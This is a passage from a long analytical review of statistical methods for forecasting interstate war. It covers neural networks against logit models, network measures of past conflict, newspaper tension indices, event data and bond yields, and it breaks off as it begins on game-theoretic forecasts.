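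Some of the logit's probabilities were above 25 per cent, in data where the average was about 4 per cent, so it did separate dangerous pairs from safe ones. Suppose, for illustration, that it gave 200 of the 2,482 test cases a 25 per cent chance, and that 50 of those 200 ended in disputes. At a threshold of 50 per cent it would have caught none of the 84 disputes, but at 20 per cent it would have caught 50 and raised 150 false alarms. If it gave the remaining cases their true rate of 1.5 per cent, its Brier score would be 0.0286. A network that gave its 28 flagged cases a 50 per cent chance and the rest 2.9 per cent would score 0.0302, which is worse.

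The example shows that comparing the models at a threshold of 0.5 cannot settle which was better. It doesn't show that the logit was better, because the real network gave a full range of probabilities. Beck and colleagues anticipated the objection and wrote that no threshold would bring the logit close to the network. They pointed to a plot of each model's probabilities against the observed frequencies, but such a plot tests calibration. Comparing the models at every threshold would have required a ROC or precision-recall curve.

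They also tried a generalized additive model, which lets each predictor have a curved effect but rules out most combinations of predictors. It caught 5.6 per cent of the disputes in the fitting data, compared with 25.3 per cent for the network. This suggests that the combinations mattered more than the curves, though again only at a threshold of 0.5. Lagazio and Russett later trained a network on balanced data, which works much like lowering the threshold. It caught 82 per cent of Cold War disputes but wrongly flagged 28 per cent of peaceful cases.

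### The exchange of 2004

In *Untangling Neural Nets* (2004), Scott de Marchi, Christopher Gelpi and Jeffrey Grynaviski objected to the logit that Beck and colleagues had compared with the network, and to how they had scored the forecasts. They estimated a fuller logit and compared it with a neural network and with linear discriminant analysis, an older method that separates the two groups of cases with a single weighted sum. The network did "not perform substantially better" than either, as quoted in FORRT's *Improving Quantitative Studies of International Conflict*, an entry in an online atlas of replications.

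Their complaint about the rival model is serious, because a weak baseline makes any new method look good. The logit of 2000 had seven predictors and no terms for combinations of them, so some of the network's advantage could have come from one or two combinations that a researcher might have added by hand, such as a shared border together with a recent dispute. Beck and colleagues had argued in 2000 that adding combinations by hand rarely works, because the researcher has to know in advance which ones matter and the added terms overlap too much for their weights to be estimated precisely. That is a good argument against adding dozens of terms, but a weaker one against adding two or three that most specialists would have suggested.

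Beck, King and Zeng (2004) defended the network in *Theory and Evidence in International Conflict*, published in the same issue of the *American Political Science Review*. They reused the data from the 2000 test and reported that the network improved on the critics' logit by as much as that logit improved on a model with no theoretical variables. They wrote that the critics had reached a different answer because the critics had not judged both models by the same criterion.

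The two verdicts are closer than they sound. To take invented figures, if the theoretical variables raised a score from 0.80 to 0.82, the network would raise it to 0.84. Beck and colleagues could then say that the network had doubled the gain, and their critics could say that 0.84 was not substantially better than 0.82. A gain equal to what the theoretical variables add may be modest, since the 2000 paper described the effects of most variables in a logit as very small. A forecaster should probably expect a network to improve somewhat on a carefully built logit, but by much less than the difference between 14 and zero.

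Beck and colleagues also argued in their reply that the network was bound to do at least as well as a logit, since a logit is a limiting case of it. It is indeed a limiting case, because the S-shaped curve is almost straight near its middle, with Λ(εz) ≈ ½ + εz/4 when ε is small. If a network has one inner curve Λ(εz), an outer weight of 4/ε and a constant of −2/ε, the total is approximately z and the network approximates the logit Λ(z). A network can therefore always fit its training data about as well as a logit with the same predictors, but it may still forecast worse if it overfits.

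The reply makes a stronger case about democracy. The effect of democracy on war was the literature's most important finding, and Beck and colleagues objected that the critics' logit had assumed the form of that effect instead of estimating it. A logit can fit only the kinds of relationship its builder allows. If pairs of moderately democratic states are the most likely to fight, a model in which more democracy always moves the risk in the same direction would miss this however much data it had.

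De Marchi objected more broadly, in *Computational and Mathematical Modeling in the Social Sciences*, that the network was built "without regard to any underlying theory" of why states fight and judged only by its forecasts. This gives too little credit to the conjecture, which is a claim about how wars come about and was the reason Beck and colleagues chose a network. But the objection matters to forecasters in practice. If they can interpret a model's weights, they can judge whether those weights still make sense after an alliance collapses or a new weapon appears. Nobody can interpret 226 overlapping weights in that way, so Beck and colleagues had to graph the network's output to find out what it had learned.

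Both sides agreed that researchers should judge models of conflict by their forecasts of cases not used to build them. De Marchi called comparisons on the fitting data "innately suspect". Beck and colleagues wrote that their critics' results were consistent with the conjecture about dangerous pairs. FORRT records the 2004 critique as a failed replication of the 2000 study. That fairly summarizes what the critics concluded about networks and logits, but the critique did not refute the conjecture.

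## Conflict history, networks and disputed issues as predictors

The 2000 neural network and the logit model it was compared with used the same seven predictors, so the comparison could not show which predictors are worth including. Most researchers judged that by statistical significance. Ward, Greenhill and Bakke (2010) argued in *The perils of policy by p-value* that this was a mistake, because it can give policymakers a distorted view of what matters most to the outbreak of war. For two models of civil war, they compared each variable's statistical significance with how much it improved prediction.

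### Why a significant variable may predict nothing

A significance test measures how unlikely an association would be if it were due to chance alone, and with enough data even a tiny association passes. Suppose half of 500,000 dyad-years have some condition, such as little trade, and disputes begin in 0.12 per cent of those and 0.08 per cent of the rest. That is 300 disputes against 200, a highly significant gap of about 4.5 standard errors. A forecaster with only this variable would have a ROC area of 0.55 and a precision-recall area of 0.0011, where random guessing would give 0.5 and 0.001. Ten times as much data at the same dispute rates would raise the gap to 14 standard errors without changing either area.

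An ordinary logit can also overstate statistical significance in data on pairs of states, because it treats all the pairs in one coalition war as independent evidence.

Ward, Siverson and Cao (2007), in *Disputes, democracies, and dependencies*, found both problems in research on the "Kantian peace", the idea that democracy, trade and shared membership of international organisations make disputes less likely. They refitted the standard model with terms for the links between disputes and tested it on held-out cases. None of the three variables had substantial predictive power, though all three had been highly significant in earlier work. Much of the usual association came from geography and from disputes that shared an initiator or a target. Pairs of democracies still had fewer disputes, so the effect of democracy may well be real, but it doesn't help much in predicting which pairs will clash.

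### Past conflict against the standard variables

Nearly ten years later, Cranmer and Desmarais compared the standard variables with the record of past conflict alone. For each year from 1979 to 2001, they forecast which states would start a conflict with which others. They treated a conflict that Iraq starts with Kuwait as a separate case from one that Kuwait starts with Iraq. They call the events serious conflicts, and sometimes wars, but most must have been lesser disputes, because they scored each of the 23 years separately and in many of those years no interstate war began.

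To forecast 1990 with a five-year window, they took every conflict that began from 1985 to 1989 and drew it as an arrow from the initiator to the target. They then described each pair of states by its place in the resulting network. The main measures were:

- memory: whether A had started a conflict with B
- flow: the number of conflicts A had started, multiplied by the number in which B had been the target
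- common enemies: the number of other states that both had fought
- community: whether an algorithm that looks for clusters put A and B in the same one

Flow gives some information even about two states that have never clashed. If A started three conflicts in the window and B was the target of two, their flow is three times two, or six.

The rival set of predictors contained the field's usual variables: joint democracy, trade dependence, shared organisations, relative power, distance, a common border, a defensive alliance and the presence of a major power. Cranmer and Desmarais tried past conflict only, the usual variables only, and both together, each with windows of one, five and ten years. They used four algorithms: logistic regression, a neural network, boosting and the elastic net. Boosting adds up many one-question decision trees, fitting each new tree mainly to the cases that the earlier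 ones got wrong. The elastic net is a logistic regression that penalises large weights. It chooses the weights β that minimise

−log L(β) + λ₁ Σ|βⱼ| + λ₂ Σβⱼ²

where L is the likelihood, a measure of how well the weights fit the data. The penalty on absolute values pushes the weights of weak predictors to exactly zero, and the penalty on squares shrinks the others. Cranmer and Desmarais set λ₂ at twice λ₁.

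The best of these models was an elastic net that used only past conflict, with a five-year window. Its area under the precision-recall curve was slightly over 0.07. Random guessing would have scored less than a seventh of that, since conflicts began in well under 1 per cent of pairs in every test year. Adding the usual variables to past conflict generally made the forecasts worse, which suggests overfitting. Models that used only the usual variables did worst.

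The highest score is probably partly due to luck, because it was the best of 36 combinations (three sets of predictors, three windows and four algorithms) tested on the same 23 years. The algorithms' margins of error also overlapped, so the elastic net's lead over boosting and the neural network is uncertain.

The ROC areas were around 0.9 and put the usual variables ahead of past conflict instead. An invented example shows how both results can be right. Suppose ten conflicts begin among 10,000 pairs of states. Past conflict flags 20 pairs, three of which fight, and ranks all the others equally. The usual variables flag 2,000 pairs that are close together or include a major power, and nine of those fight.

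| Predictors | Pairs flagged | Conflicts caught | Precision-recall area | ROC area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past conflict | 20 | 3 of 10 | 0.046 | 0.65 |
| Usual variables | 2,000 | 9 of 10 | 0.004 | 0.85 |

A forecaster who needs a short list of pairs of states to watch should start with those that have had recent conflicts. Geography and power are more useful for ruling out the thousands of pairs that will almost certainly stay at peace.

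Cranmer and Desmarais misread their best score, a precision-recall area of about 0.07, when they write that the model "accurately predicts approximately 7%" of the conflicts that occurred. The area averages precision across levels of recall, whereas the share of conflicts predicted is recall at one threshold. A model could score 0.07 by catching every conflict with about 13 false alarms for each, or by putting 7 per cent of the conflicts at the top of its list with no false alarms and ranking the rest at random. The score therefore doesn't mean that the model missed 93 per cent of conflicts, and their reading makes the result sound worse than it is. They used that reading to suggest that either the data are very noisy or the field has missed a major cause of conflict, and either may be true.

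They also found that the elastic net tended to keep memory, flow, community, a common border and shared organisations as predictors. It regularly removed trade dependence, defensive alliances, relative power, the presence of a major power and joint democracy. An elastic net can drop a variable whose information is already in the others, so this doesn't prove that alliances or democracy have no effect on war. But a forecaster who already has the recent record gains little from adding them.

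Five- and ten-year windows of history predicted conflict better than one-year windows in almost every case, usually by a wide margin, but ten-year windows did little or no better than five-year ones. Many conflict models control for history using only the previous year's disputes, and this evidence suggests that one year is too short.

### Disputes between other states

Some of the predictive value of past conflict comes from disputes that do not involve both states in a pair. The 2007 model by Ward and colleagues also used such links. Cranmer and Desmarais say that its forecasts were substantially better than those of a standard logit, but that the study did not directly compare its method with the 2000 neural network.

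*Taking Dyads Seriously* gives figures for a more flexible model of the same family. It starts from an ordinary regression and adds three terms:

score = β′xᵢⱼ + aᵢ + bⱼ + uᵢ′Dvⱼ

Here xᵢⱼ holds the usual variables for states i and j. The term aᵢ is state i's general tendency to start disputes, and bⱼ is state j's tendency to be a target. The last term is high when states similar to i tend to clash with states similar to j. It is included for cases such as Poland's part in the 2003 war against Iraq. Poland often joined coalitions led by the United States, but nothing about Poland and Iraq as a pair would have suggested a war.

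The test reused the data and variables from three well-known studies of conflict between states: Reiter and Stam (2003) on dictators and democracies, Weeks (2012) on types of autocracy, and Gibler (2017) on power parity and the entry of new states.

| Study | Years | ROC area, logit | ROC area, network model | Precision-recall area, logit | Precision-recall area, network model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
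| Reiter and Stam | 1945–1995 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Weeks | 1946–1999 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Gibler | 1816–2008 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

The area under the precision-recall curve rose by roughly 60 to 80 per cent without any new variables. Weeks's main finding, that some kinds of autocracy start more conflicts than others, was no longer statistically significant in the network model.

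These gains are probably larger than a forecaster would get. The test divided the cases at random into thirty parts, so the model's forecasts for 1975 used information from later years that a forecaster at the time could not have had. For example, Iraq was one of the states that started more conflicts than the usual variables predicted, and the model's estimate of that tendency already reflected the invasions of Iran in 1980 and Kuwait in 1990.

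Campbell, Cranmer and Desmarais (2018), in *Triangulating War*, used the stricter test, fitting a network model to 1816–1990 and forecasting 1991–2001. Their idea was that two states with a common enemy gain little by fighting each other. The model gives a probability to the whole network N of disputes in a year:

P(N) = exp(θ′h(N)) / Σ exp(θ′h(N*))

The vector h(N) contains counts of the network's features, θ holds their weights, and the sum runs over every network N* that the same states could have formed. Adding one dispute therefore multiplies the odds by e raised to the change in the weighted total of these counts.

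Two of the features matter most. A "mixed two-star" is a pair of democracies that are each in a dispute with the same autocracy, or a pair of autocracies that are each in a dispute with the same democracy. If the two states in the pair are also in a dispute with each other, the three form a "mixed triangle". The estimated weights were 0.60 for mixed two-stars and −6.86 for mixed triangles. Each mixed two-star that a new dispute would complete therefore multiplies the odds of that dispute by 1.8, and each mixed triangle divides them by about 950.

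Adding these features to the model changed the weight on joint democracy from −0.91 to 3.83, and Campbell and colleagues concluded that the democratic peace is an artefact of studying pairs of states in isolation. The reversal is less dramatic than it sounds, because two democracies with one autocratic enemy in common have a combined weight of 3.83 − 6.86 = −3.03, which still divides the odds of a dispute by about 20.

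The forecasts improved less clearly than the fit. The network model had the higher ROC area in all eleven test years, but the higher precision-recall area in only six. Campbell and colleagues count this as better performance on average. But if the two models were equally good, the network model would still have the higher precision-recall area in at least six of eleven years half the time.

The model is also hard to use for forecasting because two-stars and triangles consist of disputes in the year being forecast, so the forecaster has to simulate the whole year's disputes or wait until some have begun. The data also include states that joined a dispute later, and the network features may be better at predicting which states will join a dispute than which will start one.

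The events may also be milder than the term "fatal disputes" suggests. Campbell and colleagues define these as disputes of severity four or more. On COW's five-point hostility scale, four means any use of force, whether or not anyone died. That would explain why they can cite a "fatal" dispute between the United States and Canada over the Northwest Passage in 1991.

Cranmer and Desmarais mention a single worldwide network measure, from 2015, of how far trade, international organisations and democracies divide states into separate clusters. It improved the predictions of a typical conflict model more than all the standard control variables combined. But it has the same value for every pair of states in a given year, so it is more useful for judging how dangerous a year will be than which states will fight.

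### What the states might fight about

A network of past disputes does not show what two states have to fight over. Gleditsch and Ward (2013), in *Forecasting is Difficult, Especially about the Future*, attribute the disappointing record of conflict models partly to the omission of such issues. Most models, they argue, contain either fixed conditions that make fighting possible, such as a common border, or conditions that make it less likely, such as democracy, neither of which is a motive for fighting.

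The Issues Correlates of War data record claims by one state against another, such as claims to territory, and attempts to settle them. Adding the claims and settlement attempts as predictors improved forecasts of disputes in cases not used to fit the model.

It makes sense that a forecast would need both the claim and the record of talks. India and Pakistan have disputed Kashmir since 1947 but have gone to war in only a handful of the years since. The claim explains why the pair is dangerous, but it is present every year and so cannot help predict when war will come. Talks and their breakdown do change from year to year. Such data may be biased by hindsight, because claims that led to shooting leave more traces in the archives than claims that people forgot. A forecaster who lists live claims today will include many that people will later forget, and should expect a somewhat smaller gain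 in accuracy than the historical data suggest.

### Whether the patterns last

Most of these tests cover the Cold War and the decade after it, so forecasters today have to assume that the same patterns still hold. COW researchers reported early on that the conditions associated with war differed between the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, but later researchers looked for a single general model. Jenke and Gelpi (2017), in *Theme and Variations*, tested that assumption on held-out data and found that the model of war changes substantially between eras. They warn especially against applying Cold War findings to other periods.

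Lagazio and Russett had come to the opposite conclusion. They fitted their neural network to part of the data for 1946–1992, then tested it on the rest of that period and on 1885–1945. In their view the pattern fitted the earlier period even better than the Cold War. The counts they published point the other way:

| | Rest of 1946–1992 | 1885–1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes in the test | 318 of 26,287 | 415 of 11,686 |
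| Recall | 82% | 65% |
| False-alarm rate | 28% | 34% |
| Likelihood ratio | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Precision | 3.5% | 6.5% |
| Kappa | 0.045 | 0.056 |

Lagazio and Russett relied on kappa, which measures how far forecasts and outcomes agree beyond chance. Like precision, kappa depends on how common disputes are in the test cases. They had used most of the Cold War disputes for training, so only 1.2 per cent of the Cold War test cases were disputes, compared with 3.6 per cent of the test cases from 1885–1945. If the Cold War share had also been 3.6 per cent, the same recall and false-alarm rate would have given a kappa of about 0.12, twice the figure for 1885–1945.

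Warnings from this network were therefore much less useful outside the era it was fitted to, though still of some use. The earlier period was also an incomplete test, because Lagazio and Russett left out every year of the two world wars except 1914 and 1939. They were also testing the model on years before the ones it was fitted to. Fitting a model to 1885–1945 and testing it on the Cold War would be closer to a forecaster's position, but it is unknown whether that model would have done any better.

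Frequently refitting a model is a partial remedy. Cranmer and Desmarais refitted theirs on a rolling five-year window, and its forecasts were best in the mid-1980s and around 2000. They got worse for a while just after the Cold War, because the data from the preceding five years reflected conditions that no longer held.

### The autoregressive baseline

An autoregressive forecast uses only the recent history of the thing forecast. In its simplest form, the forecast for period t is

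yₜ = c + φ₁yₜ₋₁ + φ₂yₜ₋₂ + … + φₖyₜ₋ₖ

where y might be the number of people killed each month and the weights φ come from past data. Chadefaux and Schincariol (2025), in *Endogenous conflict and the limits of predictive optimization*, found that such forecasts match or beat more complex models, and that structural variables often add little or make the forecasts worse. They think this is to be expected. In their account conflict feeds on itself, comes in bursts and changes as the parties adapt to each other, and slow-moving conditions have little to do with its short-term course.

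Chadefaux and Schincariol forecast political violence in individual countries and did not test pairs of states. Their result agrees with Cranmer and Desmarais's, but it is evidence about wars between states only by analogy.

The analogy is weakest for onsets. *From Newswire to Nexus* (2025) reports that past conflict accounts for up to 90 per cent of the explanatory power in most models of conflict severity, and that forecasts of little or no change tend to score best. If there is fighting in 20 of 100 countries this month, and next month it continues in 19 of them, stops in one and begins in one new country, a forecast of no change has a recall and a precision of 95 per cent but misses the only onset. Cranmer and Desmarais set a harder test by forecasting new conflicts. However, they did not score first conflicts separately from repeat ones, and past conflict probably predicted the repeats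 much better.

It is also unclear why past conflict predicts future conflict so well. Fighting may cause more fighting, or a violent record may only reflect a lasting cause, such as a disputed border. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) cautions that the predictive power need not come only from the mechanisms theorists favour, such as conflicts that perpetuate themselves or spread to neighbours.

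The reason past conflict predicts future conflict matters when a forecaster chooses how far back to look. A model using a century of conflict history would still have rated France and Germany a dangerous pair in 1960, long after the causes of their wars had gone. A five-year window avoids that mistake but can miss disputes that have been quiet for longer. Thailand and Cambodia exchanged fire over their border until 2011 and then barely at all until 2025, when they fought one of the conflicts on Uppsala's list. Five years of history would have given little warning of it, whereas a list of unsettled territorial claims would have included the pair throughout.

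## Warning signals from news, event data and financial markets

Borders, alliances and territorial claims change slowly, if at all, so they are little help in predicting when a war will start. To predict the timing, researchers use records that change weekly or daily, such as newspaper reports, lists of what governments do to each other, and government bond prices.

### A tension index from old newspapers

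Chadefaux (2014), in *Early warning signals for war in the news*, argued that conflict forecasts had done poorly because nobody had a detailed, long-running measure of tension, and built one from newspapers. *Saving Human Lives* (Helbing, Brockmann and colleagues, 2014), which Chadefaux co-wrote, explains the method. Chadefaux searched the Google News Archive, which held over 60 million pages, for articles that mentioned a country together with a word such as "crisis", "clash", "discord" or "attack". Each match raised that country's score for the week, producing a weekly series for 167 countries from January 1902 to December 2011.

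Helbing and colleagues give the example of a 1914 New York Times headline, which reported that the British foreign secretary wanted a conference "to avert a general conflict" and that France and Italy agreed. The word "conflict" raises the scores of both France and Italy, although the news was about a peace proposal. France was at war within days, but Italy stayed out until the following May. The paper dates the headline 28 August, which must be wrong, because Britain and France had by then been fighting for more than three weeks. The mistake is probably in the paper, but the same error in the news archive would make a warning from before a war appear to come after it began.

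Newspapers have an advantage over the archives used to compile lists of territorial claims, because reporters wrote without knowing which disputes would lead to war. Reporters also judged events in context, which matters because a large military exercise may worry nobody, while a small incident or the absence of an expected meeting may be alarming. Helbing and colleagues found that the number of conflict-related news stories rose well before interstate wars and stayed fairly high after the wars began.

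Chadefaux then forecast wars using only information available at the time. The index predicted the onset of a war within the next few months with "up to 85% confidence", and it improved on existing methods in ranking and Brier score. The warnings came more than a year before interstate wars and six months before civil wars. The 85% figure covers both kinds of war together, so it may be too high or too low for interstate wars alone.

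### What a warning from the index is worth

*Early Warning Signals for War in the News*, an earlier conference version of Chadefaux's paper, gives the same 85 per cent for a longer horizon, the next year. It also reports that the method forecast over 70 per cent of large wars, with false alarms in 16 per cent of observations. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.70/0.16, or about 4.4, so a warning raises a 1 per cent risk (odds of 1 to 99) to about 4 per cent (odds of 4.4 to 99). This ratio is in the same range as the 3.0 for Lagazio and Russett's neural network on Cold War disputes.

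With a ratio of 4.4, a warning would raise the risk to 85 per cent only if it had already been 56 per cent. Raising it from 1 per cent to 85 per cent would take a ratio of about 560. The confidence of "up to" 85 per cent must therefore describe a few extreme cases, not an ordinary warning.

Across all 167 countries, a false-alarm rate of 16 per cent means about 27 are wrongly on alert in a typical week. Historically, one interstate war has begun every two years. With two states in each war, about one country at any time is within a year of entering one. The index would flag that country seven times in ten. Civil wars would add some correct warnings, but most countries on the list would still be ones that stayed at peace.

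The index also does not show whom a country might fight, because it scores individual countries rather than pairs. A forecaster could look at the scores for both Iran and Israel, but multiplying their likelihood ratios would count the same evidence twice, since many of the same articles raise both scores. The index is measured weekly, but it does not predict the week in which a war will start. If the score rises more than a year before a war, it is high for more than fifty weeks in which the war does not start.

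Helbing and colleagues suggest that the pattern of coverage could narrow this window. They measured the weekly change as

Δₜ = newsₜ / (1 + newsₜ₋₁)

so a rise from 19 stories to 40 gives 40/20, or 2. They also measured how much coverage varied over the past year, as a share of all the world's news. The estimated chance of an interstate war within three months increased with both. Their explanation is that negotiations can succeed until the moment fighting starts, so the closer a war is, the more observers disagree about the outcome and the more coverage swings. That is plausible, but they present it as a pattern in the historical data that could improve forecasts, which is weaker evidence than a test on later wars.

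The press might also show that a government is preparing its citizens for war. A government that intends to fight may first need public support, and the earlier book *Getting to war* proposed using activity in a country's domestic media as an early warning of international conflict. An article can therefore be evidence of either this preparation or reporters' own fears, and a keyword count cannot distinguish between them.

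### Beyond counting keywords

Most of the evidence on news analysis that goes beyond counting keywords comes from conflicts inside countries. The economists Mueller and Rauh used a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to appear together and measures how much of the news each group takes up. According to the Barcelona School of Economics' *Can machine learning help policymakers detect conflict?*, they found that reporting on conflict increases before a conflict, while reporting on subjects such as economics and legal procedures decreases. A model with only 15 topics caught about 80 per cent of civil war onsets. The decline in ordinary news, which a keyword index like Chadefaux's cannot register, may also be a useful signal before wars between states.

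Officials who receive a warning will want to know what triggered it, but complex text models are hard to interpret. In *Introducing an Interpretable Deep Learning Approach to Domain-Specific Dictionary Creation*, Häffner, Hofer and colleagues therefore used a neural network to produce a simpler tool, a list of words linked to the intensity of conflict. They trained the network on about 14,000 reports from CrisisWatch, a monthly bulletin by the International Crisis Group.

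Walterskirchen (2026), in *Text as Data for Crisis-Early Warning*, compared the main methods on one forecasting task:

- a conflict dictionary, which looks for words associated with conflict
- two sentiment dictionaries, which look for positive and negative words
- word scaling, which places each text on a single scale according to its vocabulary
- dynamic topic models, whose topics can change over time
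- a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, which represents each word in its context

A transformer could in principle distinguish a headline about averting a conflict from one about starting it. But Walterskirchen concluded that the choice of method depends on which texts and other predictors are available. Walterskirchen compared the methods on "a classical conflict prediction task". The page *About Julian Walterskirchen* gives conflict within states as the focus of the author's research, so the task was probably of that kind. The comparison is at best indirect evidence about wars between states.

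### Machine-coded events

Event data record what one actor did to another and when, for example that Iran criticised Israel on 3 May. Graduate students used to code these records by hand. In the early 1990s Philip Schrodt and colleagues wrote software that extracted them from Reuters headlines, and later projects covered more news outlets and languages. The records identify both sides, so, unlike the newspaper index, they can describe relations between a pair of states.

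In *Catching the trigger*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Herlé (2023) tested whether event data improve monthly forecasts of disputes. The events came from ICEWS, a dataset that began as an early-warning project for the American military. It sorts events into 268 types, from expressing an intent to cooperate to using conventional military force. Herlé counted each type for every pair of states in every month from 1995 to 2014, and used the previous month's counts as predictors. Herlé also included eleven structural variables, among them a shared border, the distance between capitals, existing rivalries, alliances, nuclear weapons and the years since the last dispute.

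With 187 states there were 17,391 pairs and 4,173,840 pair-months, and only 9.7 per cent of those contained any event. A dispute began in 833 of them, or about one in 5,010. Herlé kept nearly all the months with a dispute, added an equal number of peaceful ones, and used two-thirds of the resulting 9,736 cases for training and the rest for testing. The algorithms were a random forest and XGBoost, a fast form of boosting. For onsets, the scores were:

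| Measure | Random forest, structural variables only | Random forest, all variables | XGBoost, all variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| F2 | 0.254 | 0.114 | 0.132 |
| Precision-recall area | 0.233 | 0.241 | 0.255 |
| ROC area | 0.678 | 0.748 | 0.784 |

F2 combines precision P and recall R as 5PR/(4P + R), which gives recall more weight. Herlé relied on this score most and concluded that event data had a negligible or slightly harmful effect. The XGBoost model caught 30 of the 268 onsets in the test, and about half of its warnings were correct. Judging by its scores, the structural model caught about 60, with a similar share of correct warnings.

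Adding the event data to the random forest improved the other two measures, raising the ROC area from 0.68 to 0.75 and the precision-recall area very slightly. F2 depends on a threshold, here a probability of 0.5. The same threshold distorted the comparison between the neural network and the logit in 2000. Hundreds of mostly uninformative counts probably pulled the forest's probabilities towards the average, so fewer reached 0.5. The event data seem to have improved the ranking of cases somewhat, but added little at the top of the list, where a forecaster would look for warnings.

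Part of the reason may be that the event data overlap with the structural variables. In Herlé's sample, 4,297 of the 4,868 dispute months had at least one event in the data, compared with 452 of the 4,868 peaceful months. Dispute months were therefore about 9.5 times as likely to have an event. But the states that appear together in the news are neighbours, rivals and major powers, which the structural variables already identify.

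Monthly totals are also crude. Fifty hostile events may be normal for India and Pakistan but extraordinary for two quieter neighbours. Herlé suggests comparing each month with the pair's own recent average and correcting for changes in ICEWS's coverage, which grew as the project added news sources and shrank when its budget was cut. Gerner and Schrodt had earlier examined the related problem of media fatigue, in which journalists lose interest in a long crisis and the number of recorded events falls even though the danger has not.

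The onset test also counted later months of ongoing disputes as cases without an onset. These made up about 4,000 of the 8,906 such cases. The models therefore had to distinguish the first month of a dispute from the third or fourth, which no forecaster has to do, because it is usually obvious whether a dispute is under way. Both sets of predictors might have done better if the test had left those months out.

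Herlé had much better results when the target was whether a dispute was under way at all. The random forest with all variables missed only 46 of about 1,600 dispute months, and its published scores imply about 60 false alarms, for a precision of 96 per cent. Herlé suggests this model could serve as a workaround for forecasting onsets.

The model would forecast less accurately in practice than it did in the test, for two reasons. Herlé balanced the test set between dispute months and peaceful months, as the thesis acknowledges, so each peaceful month in it stands for about 2,600 in the full data. At the real proportions, the model would correctly flag about 20 pairs a month and wrongly flag about 650, so only about 3 per cent of its warnings would be correct. Herlé also split the data by month, apparently at random, so most of the dispute months in the test came from disputes that also had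 months in the training data. A forecaster would not have data from a dispute before it began.

### Government bonds before wars

Investors have money at stake, and records of bond prices go back much further than event data. War makes a government more likely to default or let inflation erode its debts, so a threat of war should lower the price of its bonds and raise their yield. Suppose a bond trades at 100 in calm times and would fall to 80 in a war. If investors put the chance of war at p, a fair price is 100 − 20p. If p is 10 per cent, the price is 98 and falls by 18 when war breaks out. If p is 90 per cent, the price is 82 and falls by only 2. A large drop at the start of a war therefore suggests that investors had not expected it.

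Chadefaux (2017), in *Market anticipations of conflict onsets*, used historical yields to estimate how much risk investors saw before conflicts between and within states from 1816 to 2007. Investors tended to underestimate the risk before a war and to react with surprise immediately after it began. Their estimates did not improve in 200 years, despite the telegraph, satellites and electronic trading. Wars involving democracies caused larger shocks.

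A shock at the outbreak does not prove that investors were wrong, however. Suppose they correctly put the chance of war at 10 per cent in each of 100 crises. The bond loses 18 in each of the ten that end in war and gains 2 in each of the 90 that end peacefully, so the gains and losses cancel out. Each war still comes as a shock, even though the investors' estimates were correct. Only comparing the wars with the peaceful crises can separate bias from ordinary uncertainty. Kapstein, Rexer and Rivera-Triviño (2023) raise the same question in *Pricing Conflict Risk*, contrasting incomplete information in the fog of war with mistaken beliefs about how likely or how costly a conflict is.

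A bond's price reflects both the probability of war and its expected cost. For a bond worth 100 in peacetime, a price of 97 implies a 15 per cent chance of war if war would cut the price to 80, but only 7.5 per cent if war would cut it to 60. Kapstein and colleagues give the First World War as an example of excessive optimism about the cost. Investors who expected a short, cheap war could have thought it likely without selling many bonds. A betting market on whether a war will start avoids this problem because the payout does not depend on how destructive the war is.

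Chadefaux's two studies found that newspapers contained signs of war more than a year ahead and that investors, who presumably read them, were still surprised. Both findings can be true. If a typical warning raises the risk from 1 per cent to 4 per cent, an investor who interprets it perfectly will still expect peace and be surprised by war. Chadefaux also suggests that governments may act on a widely expected danger and prevent the war, so the wars that do occur are disproportionately those that few people expected. If so, a good public warning will sometimes look like a false alarm in the data.

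### Crises that end peacefully

News coverage, event data and bond prices all react to crises, but most crises do not end in war. In October 1962 newspapers worldwide reported the danger of war over Cuba, and the crisis ended in a settlement. India and Pakistan massed their armies along the border after an attack on the Indian parliament in December 2001, and withdrew them the following autumn. An index of tension ought to have been high in both cases, and forecasters who put the risk of war well above normal were not mistaken, but they could not have predicted from the index how either crisis would end.

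An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 pairs of states have a crisis in a given year and five of the crises become wars, roughly the ratio of wars to disputes. An index flags 80 per cent of the crises, whether or not they end in war, and none of the calm pairs. It therefore flags four of the five pairs that go to war and raises false alarms for 76 of the 995 that stay at peace, a likelihood ratio of about 10. Among the 100 crises alone, it flags the same share of those that end in war as of those that do not, so the ratio is 1, and someone who already knows about a crisis learns nothing from the index about whether it will end in war.

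A signal of this kind is most useful for countries that nobody is watching closely. For a well-known confrontation, the forecaster needs evidence that the signal differs between crises that end in war and those that do not. The overall area under the ROC curve does not provide that evidence.

Herlé's third model, which predicted how far each dispute would escalate, seems to offer such evidence, but the test was unfair. The XGBoost version identified 95 per cent of the months that belonged to wars, with a precision of 99 per cent. Every month of a dispute carried the same label, the highest level the dispute ever reached, and the 364 war months came from only 46 disputes between pairs of states, or about eight months each. The training data therefore usually included other months of the same war. Because the structural variables hardly change from one month to the next, the model could match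 a month to its war instead of forecasting escalation. A fair test would assign whole disputes, not single months, to either the training data or the test data. Even with the advantage of the easier test, adding event data did not help. The average score across the six levels of escalation was 0.90 for the best structural model and 0.87 for the best model that also used events.

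## Game-theoretic forecasts and standing early-warning systems

News coverage and event data can show that two governments are in a crisis, but they are a poor guide to whether it will end in war. Game-theoretic models address that question directly by calculating what each side would choose, given what it wants and what it could gain by force. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita has used such models to make forecasts since the 1980s, many of them for the CIA. Other researchers have built standing systems that publish forecasts on a schedule. Unlike most statistical models of war, both approaches have produced at least some forecasts that were made before the outcomes were known and can be checked against them.

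### Three numbers for each actor

Bueno de Mesquita's original forecasting model handles one issue at a time, and the possible outcomes must lie along a scale. Experts give each actor three numbers: its position on the scale, its capability (how much influence it could exert) and its salience (how much the issue matters to it). In *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model*, Scholz, Calbert and Smith reconstructed the model from his publications because the company that owns the code has not released it. They used his example of ten European governments negotiating how many years to delay emission standards for medium-sized cars.

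Each government's weight is its capability multiplied by its salience. Germany, for example, has 0.16 × 80 = 12.8.

| Position | Governments | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | Germany, Netherlands, Denmark, Luxembourg | 24.8 |
| 7 years | Belgium, Greece, Ireland | 9.3 |
| 10 years | France, Italy, United Kingdom | 33.6 |

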